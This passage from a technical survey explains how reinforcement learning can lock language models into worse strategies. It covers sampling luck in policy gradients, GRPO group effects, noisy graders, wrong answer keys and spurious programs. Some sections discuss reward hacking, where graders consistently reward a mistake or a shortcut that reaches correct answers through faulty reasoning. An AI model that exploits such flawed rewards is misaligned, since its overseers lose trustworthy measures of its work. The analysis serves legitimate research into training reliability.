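Denrell and March left open whether the benefit of slow learning outweighs its drawback. *Cautious Exploitation*, a later simulation study, measured both. Each simulated organization made 100 choices among 100 options with different success rates, using the updating rule above. The study varied $\phi$ and how often the organization chose an option other than its favourite.

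The best combination was the slowest updating, with $\phi = 0.1$, and no deliberate exploration. It earned about 21% less than an organization that always chose the best option, compared with around 32% less for fast updating. To see why, suppose an option starts at 0.5, like the untested ones, and succeeds three times. With $\phi = 0.5$ its score rises to 0.94, but a single failure halves it to 0.47 and the organization switches to an untested one. With $\phi = 0.1$ the score rises only to 0.64, but it takes three failures in a row to bring it below 0.5.

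The slow organizations did better overall because, once they had found an option in the top tenth, they almost never abandoned it after a bad result. They were no better at finding good options. They typically tried only seven or eight of the 100 and got stuck on mediocre ones more often. Slow updating combined with a lot of exploration was the worst policy, with a loss of about 44%. The scores stayed close together, so the organization kept switching between options.

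Exploration became useful again when the simulation removed the noise, so that one try revealed an option's true value. It also helped when organizations judged each option by its average result over all past tries. The first few results change an average a lot and later ones hardly move it, so an organization that doesn't explore settles too early. With ten options, the best version of averaging with exploration lost about 12%, slightly more than the 11% lost by slow updating without exploration. The study covers organizations that keep a separate score for each option, which a language model trained by policy gradient does not do.

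### What this means for lock-in

The fourth premise of the argument for lock-in is that later results do not correct the error. The hot stove effect suggests that this is more likely to be true after an unlucky failure than after a lucky success. A lucky success leads the learner to try the strategy more often, and the new results tend to correct the error, whereas after an unlucky failure the learner tries the strategy less often and has fewer chances to correct it.

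Take strategies A and B again, which succeed 50% and 60% of the time. Suppose a learner tries each four times and from then on always uses the one with the higher average. If A succeeds in all four tries, its average starts at 100% but falls toward 50% as the learner keeps using it. The learner will eventually return to B if B's average is above 50%. But B has about an 18% chance of succeeding at most once in its four tries. Its average is then 25% or lower, and A's average will rarely fall far enough for the learner to return to B.

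In the second case, the learner ends up with a fairly accurate estimate of A but still uses the wrong strategy. Watching A more closely would not help, because the mistake is in the estimate of B.

Strategies that succeeded by luck can also last. Correcting them takes repeated trials, so a firm may never correct one that it uses only once or twice a decade. Correction can also be slow when a strategy usually works but occasionally fails badly. If an option yields +1 in 99 rounds out of 100 and −200 in the other, its average payoff is about −1, yet a learner has a 60% chance of using it 50 times without a loss. Near misses slow correction further if the learner counts them as successes.

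Correction also depends on failures counting against the strategy that produced them. When a learner keeps an average, each failure lowers it, but some training rules can reinforce whatever the learner happens to try. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, a failed rollout has an advantage of zero and leaves the policy unchanged, so each later success reinforces a strategy that got lucky early, while its own failures don't directly weaken it.

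## How a policy gradient can stop trying the better option

Lock-in can happen even when there is only one decision to make. In a bandit problem, the learner picks one of a few options, receives its reward, updates its policy and picks again. To isolate the effect of sampling, suppose that strategy A now always gives a reward of 0.5 and strategy B always gives 0.6. Chance then affects only which option the learner picks.

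The learner keeps a score $\theta(a)$ for each option $a$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\theta(b)}}$$

A higher score means a higher probability. No probability ever reaches exactly zero, so every option always has some chance of coming up again.

### The circle between sampling and updating

When the learner draws option $a$ and receives reward $R$, ordinary policy gradient without a baseline changes the scores like this:

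$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,(1-\pi(a))\,R, \qquad \theta(b) \leftarrow \theta(b) - \eta\,\pi(b)\,R \ \text{ for every other } b$$

Any positive reward makes the drawn option more likely, even if another option would have given a larger reward. The average update still favours B, because B's expected reward is higher. But if the learner happens to draw A several times at the start, A becomes more likely, so the learner draws and reinforces it more often. How rarely the learner ends up trying B depends on how much probability B loses each time.

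Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, compared this rule with natural policy gradient, which divides the reward by the probability of the option drawn:

$$\theta(a) \leftarrow \theta(a) + \eta\,\frac{R}{\pi(a)}$$

The learner draws a rare option less often, but the division makes it reinforce that option more strongly each time, so on average each option's score rises in proportion to its reward. If the learner could calculate this average exactly, it would approach the best option exponentially fast, whereas under ordinary policy gradient the gap would shrink only in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates.

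With sampled draws, the faster method can fail completely. Once A is likely, each draw of A adds about $\eta R$ to A's score and leaves B's where it was. The table shows how much probability B has left if the learner starts at 50% each, uses a learning rate of 1 and draws nothing but A:

| Draws of A in a row | B's probability, natural policy gradient | B's probability, ordinary policy gradient |
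|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.27% | 9.4% |
| 100 | about 10⁻²² | 1.0% |

The chance that the learner draws A forever is the product of A's probabilities at every step. This product stays above zero only if B's probabilities add up to a finite total. Under natural policy gradient, B's probability soon shrinks by about 40% with each draw, so the total is finite. Multiplying A's probabilities together gives a 24% chance that the learner never tries B.

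Under ordinary policy gradient, a draw of A widens the gap between the two scores by $2\eta R\,\pi(B)$, which here equals $\pi(B)$, so the steps get smaller as B becomes rarer. When the odds in favour of A are large, B's probability is about one divided by the odds, so each draw of A raises the odds by about 1. After $t$ draws of A in a row, the odds are roughly $t$ to 1 and B's probability is about $1/t$. The sum of these probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so the chance of drawing A forever is zero. Even after 100 draws of A in a row, the chance that the next 9,900 are all A is only about 1%.

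### The committal rate

Mei and colleagues turned this contrast into a general measure. Suppose an algorithm draws option $a$ at every step, and let $\pi_t(a)$ be the option's probability after $t$ steps. The committal rate is the largest power $\alpha$ (strictly, the supremum of the powers) for which some constant $C$ keeps the remaining probability below this limit at every step:

$$1-\pi_t(a) \le \frac{C}{t^{\alpha}}$$

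Under ordinary policy gradient, the remaining probability shrinks like $1/t$, so the committal rate is 1. Natural policy gradient shrinks it exponentially, which is faster than any power of $t$, so its rate is infinite. They prove that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best option only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse option. A low rate isn't enough, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of 0 and learns nothing.

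This leads to a trade-off between speed and certainty. An algorithm that commits equally fast to good and bad options can converge faster than $1/t$ only if it has some chance of failing to reach the best option. Avoiding this trade-off requires outside information, such as a baseline set between the best and second-best rewards.

One way to reduce the risk is to run several independent copies and keep the best. If each run had a 30% chance of failing, five runs would all fail about 0.2% of the time. Mei and colleagues also use the theory to explain why practical algorithms such as PPO can succeed with one random seed and fail with another. Researchers often interpret PPO as a form of natural policy gradient, but the theorems don't cover its clipped updates, which GRPO adopted, so this explanation is less certain than the results for the simple rules.

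All of these results assume rewards without noise, so a learner can lock in the worse option even when no reward is misleading. A lucky reward can also start this process, and it makes it harder to prove that the process ends.

### Why ordinary policy gradient eventually recovers

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proved that ordinary policy gradient converges to the best option with probability 1 even when rewards are noisy, provided the rewards are bounded and the learning rate is a small enough constant. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to any constant learning rate.

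The central step is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that from some point on, the learner drew only A. The probabilities of the other options, summed over all later draws, would then be finite, because otherwise the learner would almost surely draw one of them again. Each draw of A changes A's score by an amount proportional to those probabilities, so A's score would stay bounded. The other scores would stay bounded too, because the learner stopped drawing those options. But if every score is bounded, every option's probability stays above some fixed minimum, so the learner would almost surely draw the others again, which contradicts the assumption.

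The policy therefore keeps trying at least two options forever. If there are only two, the average update always favours the better one, and the proof shows that this advantage eventually outweighs the noise. A longer proof extends the result to any finite number of options.

So in this setting a lucky start can't lock in a bad option permanently. However, the guarantee covers only a single decision with a finite list of options, each with its own score, and no two with exactly the same average reward. It also doesn't put a useful limit on how long recovery can take. The 2023 result gives a convergence rate of $1/t$, but the constant depends on the problem and the starting point and may be very large.

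A rough calculation shows how long the wait can be. If B's probability is $p$, the average update raises the log of B's odds by $0.2\,\eta\,p(1-p)$, where 0.2 is twice the difference in reward. Following this average and ignoring the noise, with a learning rate of 0.1, B needs this many updates to get back to 50%:

| B's starting probability | Updates to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 5,400 |
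| 0.01% | about 500,000 |
| 0.0001% | about 50 million |

If B is 100 times rarer, recovery takes about 100 times as long. Drawing more samples per update reduces the noise but doesn't speed up the average movement. Several of the language-model experiments described below lasted fewer than 1,000 updates. Their learning rates aren't comparable with the one in this example, but lock-in that is temporary in theory can outlast a real training run.

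Mode collapse is the loss of different ways to solve a problem. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) defines it as probability concentrating on fewer solutions, since a softmax policy almost never removes a solution altogether.

### Groups that leave out the better strategy

GRPO gets no gradient from a group unless it contains both a success and a failure. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. *I-SDPO* (2026) gives the example of a 10% success rate, at which about 18.5% of groups of 16 fail completely. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, even groups of 128 give no update 98.7% of the time. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems of this kind the dead zone. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training.

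A group in which everything fails wastes computing time, but it does not itself make the good strategy rarer. More harm comes from a group that has both successes and failures but happens to leave out the good strategy, because the update then strengthens its rivals. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often this happens. If $\mu$ is the chance that an attempt is correct, and $\tau$ the chance that it is correct and uses a particular rare strategy, the probability for a group of $N$ is:

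$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

The first term is the chance that the rare strategy doesn't appear. The other two remove the groups that give no update, because everything in them succeeded or everything failed. Suppose half of all attempts are correct and 2% use the rare strategy:

| Group size | Chance of an update that misses the rare strategy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 48% |
| 8 | 84% |
| 32 | 52% |
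| 128 | 8% |

Very small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare strategy. Groups of intermediate size, which are common in practice, are the most likely to produce an update without including it. In a language-model experiment, training with groups of 8 instead of 2 improved accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems the model solved within 256 attempts. One remedy is to shrink the update on problems the model already solves most of the time. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with groups of 8, this raised the share of maths problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%.

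The push on a rare strategy also weakens as it becomes rarer. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proves that if no advantage exceeds $B$ in size, the average size of the push on the strategy's score is at most $2B\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the strategy's probability. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the average push is at most about $0.002B$. The bound covers pushes in both directions, so a very rare strategy also loses probability slowly.

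Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated how often a strategy reaches this state by chance. Their policy chose among 300 possible responses, some of which belonged to two equally correct strategies. In 832 of 900 runs, one strategy became so rare within 1,000 updates that a group contained less than one example of it on average. The strategy rose back above that level within the next 200 updates in only 2.6% of those runs.

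In the simulation, both strategies earn exactly the same reward, a case the convergence proofs exclude, so the result doesn't contradict them even though it looks much worse than they suggest. A difference in reward would tend to make a better strategy more common again after it became rare, but equal rewards have no such effect. The simulation is therefore good evidence that sampling alone can make a strategy rare, but weaker evidence that a better strategy would stay rare.

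### How many successes a run needs to see

The puzzle-game experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues do include a better alternative. The game had nine rules about which tool removes which obstacle. When the original training games rarely showed the switch to a second tool, reinforcement learning usually taught the switch for every rule or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 ended with the switch learned for no rule, 53 for all nine and 19 for some of them.

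These models applied what they learned on one obstacle to others, rather than treating each obstacle as a separate bandit problem. In one run, the model never tried the second tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other obstacles to switch after repeated failure. Shared learning of this kind can raise the probability of a strategy that would have stayed unlikely if each option had a separate score.

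As the first section mentioned, a run had an even chance of learning the switch when about 35 groups were expected to contain a winning switch. The chance was one in ten at about 10 such groups and nine in ten at about 80. A group with several winning switches counts only once because the extra wins add little, so it matters how a developer divides a fixed number of attempts into groups. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only 3 of 10 did with groups of 64 and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

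That is consistent with the formula from Plyusov and colleagues, in which very large groups are the safest, because the formula gives the risk per update. Larger groups protect a strategy better at each update, but they allow fewer updates for the same money, so the strategy has fewer separate chances to be reinforced.

Repeating problems also helped. When 400 problems appeared eight times each instead of once, 10 in 10 runs learned the switch, up from 1 in 10. These runs were also eight times as long, but even with the number of groups held fixed, runs that saw fewer problems more often did better.

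Splitting one budget into two, four or eight fresh starts reduced the number of successes from 9 in 10 to 7, 5 and 3, even though success in any one start was enough. Independent copies are useful for natural policy gradient because a failed run may be stuck permanently. In the puzzle game, a failed run had usually just had too few successes to learn from, and restarting discarded its progress. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues continued training 30 failed runs, 21 learned the switch. Starting from the original model worked in 9 of 10 cases, but the difference between these rates is small enough to be chance.

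In these runs, then, lock-in depended mostly on the amount of training, but the training needed to escape it increases quickly as the required switch gets rarer. Based on the count, a switch ten times rarer than the one that more training recovered would need about 40 times the original amount of training for an even chance of recovery.

### Success on a few problems can narrow the rest

A model may succeed on only a few of the problems in its training set. In *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Barke (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 500 hard maths problems, with groups of 16 attempts and an initial success rate of about 2%. If every problem had that rate, 72% of groups would contain no success. But the successes were concentrated on a few problems, so the model learned even less from the others.

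Ordinary training worked better than the versions with hints for about the first 250 of the 500 updates, and worse after that. By the end, the model given ordinary training could solve fewer problems over many attempts than it could before training. Kim and Barke conclude that training had reinforced the few early successes until the model had nearly memorized them.

In the hinted versions, a copy of the model saw part of a solution before each attempt, and the model being trained learned from the resulting successes. These runs avoided the collapse and increased the number of problems the model could solve when given many attempts. One version corrected for how hints change which solutions come up. Its gain over ordinary training was statistically reliable when the model had many attempts at each problem, but too small to be reliable when it had only one.

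Hints can also introduce bias. Without a correction, training effectively multiplies each solution's reward by the ratio of its frequency with the hint to its frequency without it. If a hint raises the frequency of one correct solution from 1% to 10% and lowers that of another from 4% to 2%, the first gets an effective reward of 10 and the second gets 0.5. In a simulation where the guidance favoured answers worth half a point over answers worth a full point, training settled on the half-point answers.

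The narrowing can also spread to problems the model has never solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared models during training with their original versions, drawing the same number of samples from each. The models in training solved problems faster at first but eventually solved fewer in total. They also gave fewer different answers to problems they had not yet solved. Those problems had produced no reward and therefore no update, so the loss of variety must have come from training on other problems.

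Generalization across problems can therefore help or hurt. In the puzzle game, it spread the switching habit from one obstacle to the rest, while here it spread a loss of variety. Neither could happen in a simple bandit with one score per option.

### Agents that settle too early

A language model can also stop exploring within a single conversation, before training changes its parameters. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, gave models a bandit problem in text, with ten labelled buttons and a record of their earlier choices and rewards. After 50 choices, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model had tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions had tried 65%. The models did almost all their exploring in the first ten choices, then mostly stayed with the best button they had found.

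This can happen even when a model knows which button to press. The researchers asked the largest model to use a standard method, the upper confidence bound, which gives extra credit to options with few trials. The model identified the right button 87% of the time. But in 58% of all decisions, it identified the right button and then pressed the best of those it had already tried instead.

After 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, the smallest model was trying fewer buttons than before, but by 30,000 it was trying about 12 percentage points more. An additional reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70% and brought the model's total reward closer to that of an expert. Reinforcement learning may have helped partly because each choice was also credited with later rewards, so a press that revealed a good button could earn credit from the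 rest of the game. There are no such later rewards when the task is to give a single maths answer.

The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact figures are probably a poor guide to current systems. The experiment does show that training on a reward can teach a model to explore, if exploring helps it earn that reward.

### Rewards for trying something different

Song and colleagues tried to preserve variety in maths training by adding a bonus for unusual final answers. Counting every possible chain of reasoning would be hopeless, but even with a large number of samples their models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. If $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$, the bonus is:

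$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

This helped the models solve more of the training problems but did not reliably improve their test results. The authors suspect that the bonus rewarded the models for returning to answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until the model has given it four times, and a penalty after that.

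On a task with noisy outcomes, however, a second visit provides new information. These bonuses come from bandit problems, in which one failure is weak evidence, and the square root reflects how slowly an average becomes reliable. If a good strategy fails because of an outage, the bonus makes the learner more likely to try it again. Song and colleagues tested only problems with fixed answers, so it is still unknown how well the bonus would work with noisy rewards.

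A different version penalizes answers that repeat within the current group. On unsolved problems, it raised the number of different answers in a group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4. By the end of training, it gave the best results when the model had many attempts at each problem, but it solved fewer training problems than the historical bonus. A model can avoid the penalty by giving the same eight wrong answers in every group.

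Other methods protect variety in the reasoning itself. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that training tends to eliminate rare words that start a useful new line of thought. Its method protects these words while filtering out the least likely words, which are mostly noise. This kept training productive for around 3,000 updates and made test accuracy 2.66 percentage points higher than the alternatives did.

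A more basic limit of bonuses based on final answers is that they can't distinguish between methods that reach the same answer. If a sound method and a lucky shortcut both arrive at 42, they share one count and get the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't favor keeping the sound method over the shortcut.

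## Random grading errors and answers that are right by coincidence

A grader that reverses one verdict in ten at random gives no method a lasting advantage. But a shortcut that reaches a problem's correct answer through faulty reasoning earns the reward every time that problem comes up. Most research on noisy rewards is about random reversals, so its fairly reassuring results don't necessarily apply to answers that are right by coincidence.

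### When the grader errs at random

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether grading errors only slow training down or can also change where it ends up. Their model uses two error rates. The false-positive rate $\delta_{FP}$ is the chance that a bad answer passes, and the false-negative rate $\delta_{FN}$ is the chance that a good answer fails. A good answer therefore passes with probability $1-\delta_{FN}$, the true-positive rate. Youden's index is the gap between the two chances of passing:

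$$J = (1-\delta_{FN}) - \delta_{FP}$$

A perfect grader has $J = 1$ and a coin flip has $J = 0$. If $J$ is negative, the grader passes bad answers more often than good ones.

Suppose a model gets a problem right 1% of the time, and the grader makes each kind of error 10% of the time, so $J = 0.8$. About 92% of the answers that pass are wrong. Training still favours the right answer on average, because right answers pass 90% of the time and wrong answers only 10%. The update depends on each answer's pass rate per attempt, since the baseline subtracts the average reward from every attempt's reward.

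GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p$ is the probability of a bad answer, the average reward is $q = (1-\delta_{FN}) - Jp$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma(p) = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. With small steps and very large groups, $p$ changes at this rate:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

One factor of $p(1-p)$ appears because learning requires both good and bad answers to compare. The other comes from the softmax function, which turns a change in score into a smaller change in probability when $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

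Everything on the right-hand side except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether accuracy rises or falls. If $J$ is positive, bad answers die out and accuracy approaches 100%, while if $J$ is negative, good answers die out. If $J$ is zero, accuracy doesn't change on average, although the next section describes models that changed a great deal under uninformative rewards.

Rad and colleagues sum up the positive case as "rate, not fate", and estimate that $J = 0.5$ roughly doubles the training needed. That estimate holds midway through training. But when both error rates are 25% and only 1% of answers are still bad, the equation predicts that learning is about a ninth as fast as with a perfect grader, because nearly all the answers the grader rejects by then are good.

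The result also assumes that nothing limits how far the policy moves from the original model. Many developers add a KL penalty, which grows with that distance. Rad and colleagues show that training then stops where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower $J$ leaves more bad answers at that point, so noise does change the final result.

### Training with a deliberately noisy grader

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They reversed the test results at random and ran each setting five times, with groups of eight and 1,410 updates. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

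| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at $J = 0$ matches the equation well. The claim about the final result is harder to check, because the noisy runs were still behind when training ended. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell from these runs whether the gap would eventually close.

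False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. Rad and colleagues link this to the speed of learning late in training, but their formulas for that stage give faster learning when the grader has no false negatives, which is the opposite of what they observed. The equation fits the result better at the start of training. For a problem that the model gets wrong 87% of the time, it gives learning more than twice as fast when all the grading errors are false negatives as when they are all false positives. Allowing for groups of only eight reduces the difference to about a quarter but doesn't reverse it.

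*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that training on code tolerates random errors. Raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the peak test score only from 0.892 to 0.869. But each setting was run with only one random seed, and a peak score doesn't show any later decline.

Models vary a lot in how much reward noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on a random share of questions. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from about 5% to 72% on a standard maths test, compared with 76% without noise. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is still 0.4. The equation has no term that would explain the difference.

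### The most common correct strategy wins

Rad and colleagues also looked at competition between correct strategies. Let $y_i$ be strategy $i$'s share of all the correct answers. Its share changes at this rate:

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = \kappa\, y_i\Big(y_i - \sum_j y_j^2\Big)$$

The factor $\kappa$ is positive whenever $J$ is. Suppose three correct strategies have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The squares of these shares sum to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so only the first strategy grows, and it eventually supplies all the correct answers.

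All three strategies earn the same reward each time, but the most common one appears more often in each group, so its score rises faster. Among wrong strategies, training pushes hardest against the most common one, and the rest become more evenly spread.

So a small early lead can decide which correct strategy survives, even with a perfect grader. This is harmless if the strategies are equally good. But "correct" means only that the final answer is right, which includes a shortcut that always reaches the right answer on the training problems. If the shortcut is more common than the sound method at the start, then according to the equation it will replace the sound method.

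### What an equation for averages leaves out

The equation for $p$ describes the average update, but a real run samples only a handful of rollouts at a time, so its updates fluctuate around that average. Rad and colleagues compare these fluctuations to genetic drift, in which a gene can spread through a small population by chance. The fluctuations shrink as $1/\sqrt{G}$, where $G$ is the group size, and would occur even with a perfect grader.

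Random grading errors can change the policy even when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose each rollout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and groups contain eight rollouts. More than 99% of groups then contain only wrong answers. A perfect grader fails all of these answers, so those groups don't change the policy. If the grader instead passes 10% of wrong answers, about 56% of all groups contain no right answer but still produce an update, because at least one wrong answer passed. On average these updates don't favor any particular wrong answer, but each one changes the policy, and there are about 70 of them for every group that contains the right answer.

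In the equation, even a tiny probability on the right answer is enough for a full recovery. But a positive $J$, like the convergence proofs for bandits, doesn't rule out lock-in that lasts longer than a real training run.

### Wrong answer keys

Random grading errors can cancel out over many attempts, but a wrong answer key causes the same error every time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on problems whose answer key contained one of the model's own supposedly wrong answers. Earlier researchers had found that this data did surprisingly little harm, but when Zhu and Kang checked it, they found that at least 16% of those answers were right.

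After they removed those problems, the trained model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct answer keys, and no better than one rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The model earned 149% more reward from the wrong answer keys than from correct ones, because it already tended to give the answers in the wrong keys. Its responses also became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". Training on wrong keys slightly improved the model's first attempts, but when it had several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. This is close to the lock-in argument, except that the undeserved reward comes from a faulty key rather than from luck.

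Ordinary human mistakes caused similar losses. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and 372 needed correction. Five large models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the originals.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Training reliably pushes the model toward right answers only if $J$, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, is positive on each problem and not just on average. When the key is wrong, the right answer never passes, so $J$ is zero at best. Suppose 10% of keys are wrong, and on those problems 40% of the model's wrong answers match the key. If the model errs equally often on all problems, the overall true-positive rate is 90% and the false-positive rate is 4%. The overall $J$ is then high, at 0.86, but on every problem with a wrong key it is −0.4,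 and training pushes the model toward the key's wrong answer.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two results in much the same way. A practical disagreement remains over which kind of error is typical. Zhu and Kang argue that random reversals are a poor model of real training, where a program usually grades a given answer the same way each time. They also tested a method that corrects the reward for a known error rate. Even with the true rate, the method didn't compensate for the wrong keys, since you can't tell from a single rate which keys are wrong.

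A wrong key misleads the model only if the model sometimes gives the answer in the key. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call such a key active. If the key is inactive, every rollout fails and the group produces no update, so the problem is wasted but the model doesn't learn the wrong answer. This fits less well with another of Zhu and Kang's results, in which training with random whole numbers as keys left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before. Perhaps guessing a number was the only behaviour that was ever rewarded, because a guess occasionally matched the key.

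Learning from other problems can partly protect the model from wrong answer keys. Yang and colleagues found that when half the keys were wrong, accuracy on the affected problems at first rose as fast as on the rest, and fell behind only later. Their remedy uses that early period to replace a problem's key with the model's most common answer, if that answer is stable and becoming more common. This raised average maths scores by 3.6 to 3.9 points over a wide range of error rates.

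If training were locking in a wrong answer, that answer would also be stable and increasingly common. The method's proof assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the one in the answer key, which is when lock-in is least worrying.

### When the same mistake pays everywhere

Incomplete tests also make the same error every time, but they may do much less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared training with about 3 tests per programming task to training with about 105. The smaller set inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but models trained with it scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks, and the analysis ruled out a loss above 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The share of rewards going to false positives stayed flat over 400 updates.

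One reason may be that a correct program usually passes incomplete tests too, so it gets the same reward as a wrong program that passes, whereas a wrong answer key always marks the right answer as incorrect. The wrong programs also had little in common. In the largest group of errors, all 55 were different, so the model had no single trick to reuse across tasks. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they could still have found such a trick with longer training.

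Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built graders that rewarded the same kind of mistake on every problem. They trained models to add decimal numbers and made the grader accept any answer close enough to the right one. Within about 50 updates, the models passed almost every time. Every rollout in a group then had the same reward, so the models stopped learning well below the accuracy reached by training with a correct grader.

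When the grader instead rejected correct answers in a common format, the models dropped the format and nearly caught up. A model can learn to avoid consistent false negatives, but it has no incentive to abandon a type of wrong answer that the grader consistently accepts.

The grader's overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much it harmed learning. In one comparison, a grader that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides made more mistakes but only caused learning to level off. These cases are closer to reward hacking than to luck, because the grader reliably rewards the mistake.

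### Programs that are right by coincidence

The clearest early examples of coincidental success come from semantic parsing, which translates sentences into programs. Researchers call a program spurious if it produces the right result without capturing the meaning of the sentence. In the example from Guu and colleagues in the first section, the sentence is about a man in a yellow hat, but a program that moves the person in the red shirt produces the same scene. Rewarding that program teaches the model that "yellow hat" means "red shirt".

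There are many such programs because there are many ways to refer to the same thing. A program can identify a person by hat, shirt or position, and can describe the destination in several ways. The choices multiply with each further action. One of the three parts of the dataset allowed more than $10^{15}$ valid programs. This is why the average example had the 1,600 or more successful programs mentioned in the first section.

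Guu and colleagues identified two reasons training comes to favor these programs. The first is biased exploration. A model that picks each symbol of a program almost at random is much more likely to write a short program than a long one, and in their illustration this makes a short spurious program 100 times as likely as the correct one. If the probabilities are 1% and 0.01%, a set of 32 samples has a 28% chance of including the spurious program and a 0.3% chance of including the correct one.

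The other is the size of the update. Even if the learner could examine every program, a policy gradient weights each one by its current probability. If the spurious program is 100 times as likely as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the update, although both earn the same reward. The most common correct strategy comes to dominate in Rad and colleagues' equation for the same reason.

### Giving rare programs a better chance

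Guu and colleagues proposed a remedy for each problem. For exploration, they started from beam search, which builds programs one symbol at a time and keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial programs at each step. Beam search never keeps duplicates, but it always favours programs to which the model already gives high probability. They therefore sometimes chose a candidate at random when filling each place.

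On sequences of five instructions in the part of the dataset about people moving around, this raised accuracy from 20.1% to 33.5% with a beam size of 32. Ordinary beam search reached only 13.9% with a beam size of 128, so searching more widely with the same bias did not help.

For the update, they changed how much weight each successful program receives. If $q(z)$ is program $z$'s share of the probability among the successful programs that the search found, its new weight is:

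$$q_\beta(z) = \frac{q(z)^\beta}{\sum_{z'} q(z')^\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ the odds stay at 100 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ they fall to 10 to 1, and with $\beta = 0$ every successful program gets the same weight. Changing $\beta$ from 1 to 0 raised accuracy on the same task from 33.5% to 42.4%.

On Tangrams, another part of the dataset, the same change lowered accuracy from 34.3% to 23.5%. Equal weights help every rare spurious program as much as a rare correct one, and they discard what the model has learned about which programs are plausible. Guu and colleagues suggest starting with a low $\beta$ and raising it as the model improves.

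Their full system, which combined both remedies with an improved way of tracking what a program had done so far, compared with two standard methods as follows:

| Accuracy after five instructions | Alchemy | Tangrams | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 44.6% | 37.3% | 33.9% |
| Ordinary beam search and weights | 47.3% | 32.2% | 32.5% |
| Full system | 52.9% | 37.1% | 46.2% |

On one training example, the model trained with ordinary beam search put 89% of its probability on a spurious program that moved person number 2 to position 2. In testing, its programs identified people only by position, never by their clothes. The full system spread its probability over several successful programs. The most likely of these was correct and had a probability of 12%. The beam search model had the higher expected reward on that example, despite its worse understanding.

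Neither remedy identifies which programs are spurious. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, in general, the information available to a learner in ordinary training is not enough to detect the errors its grader accepts. Their method adds information by auditing some of the answers.

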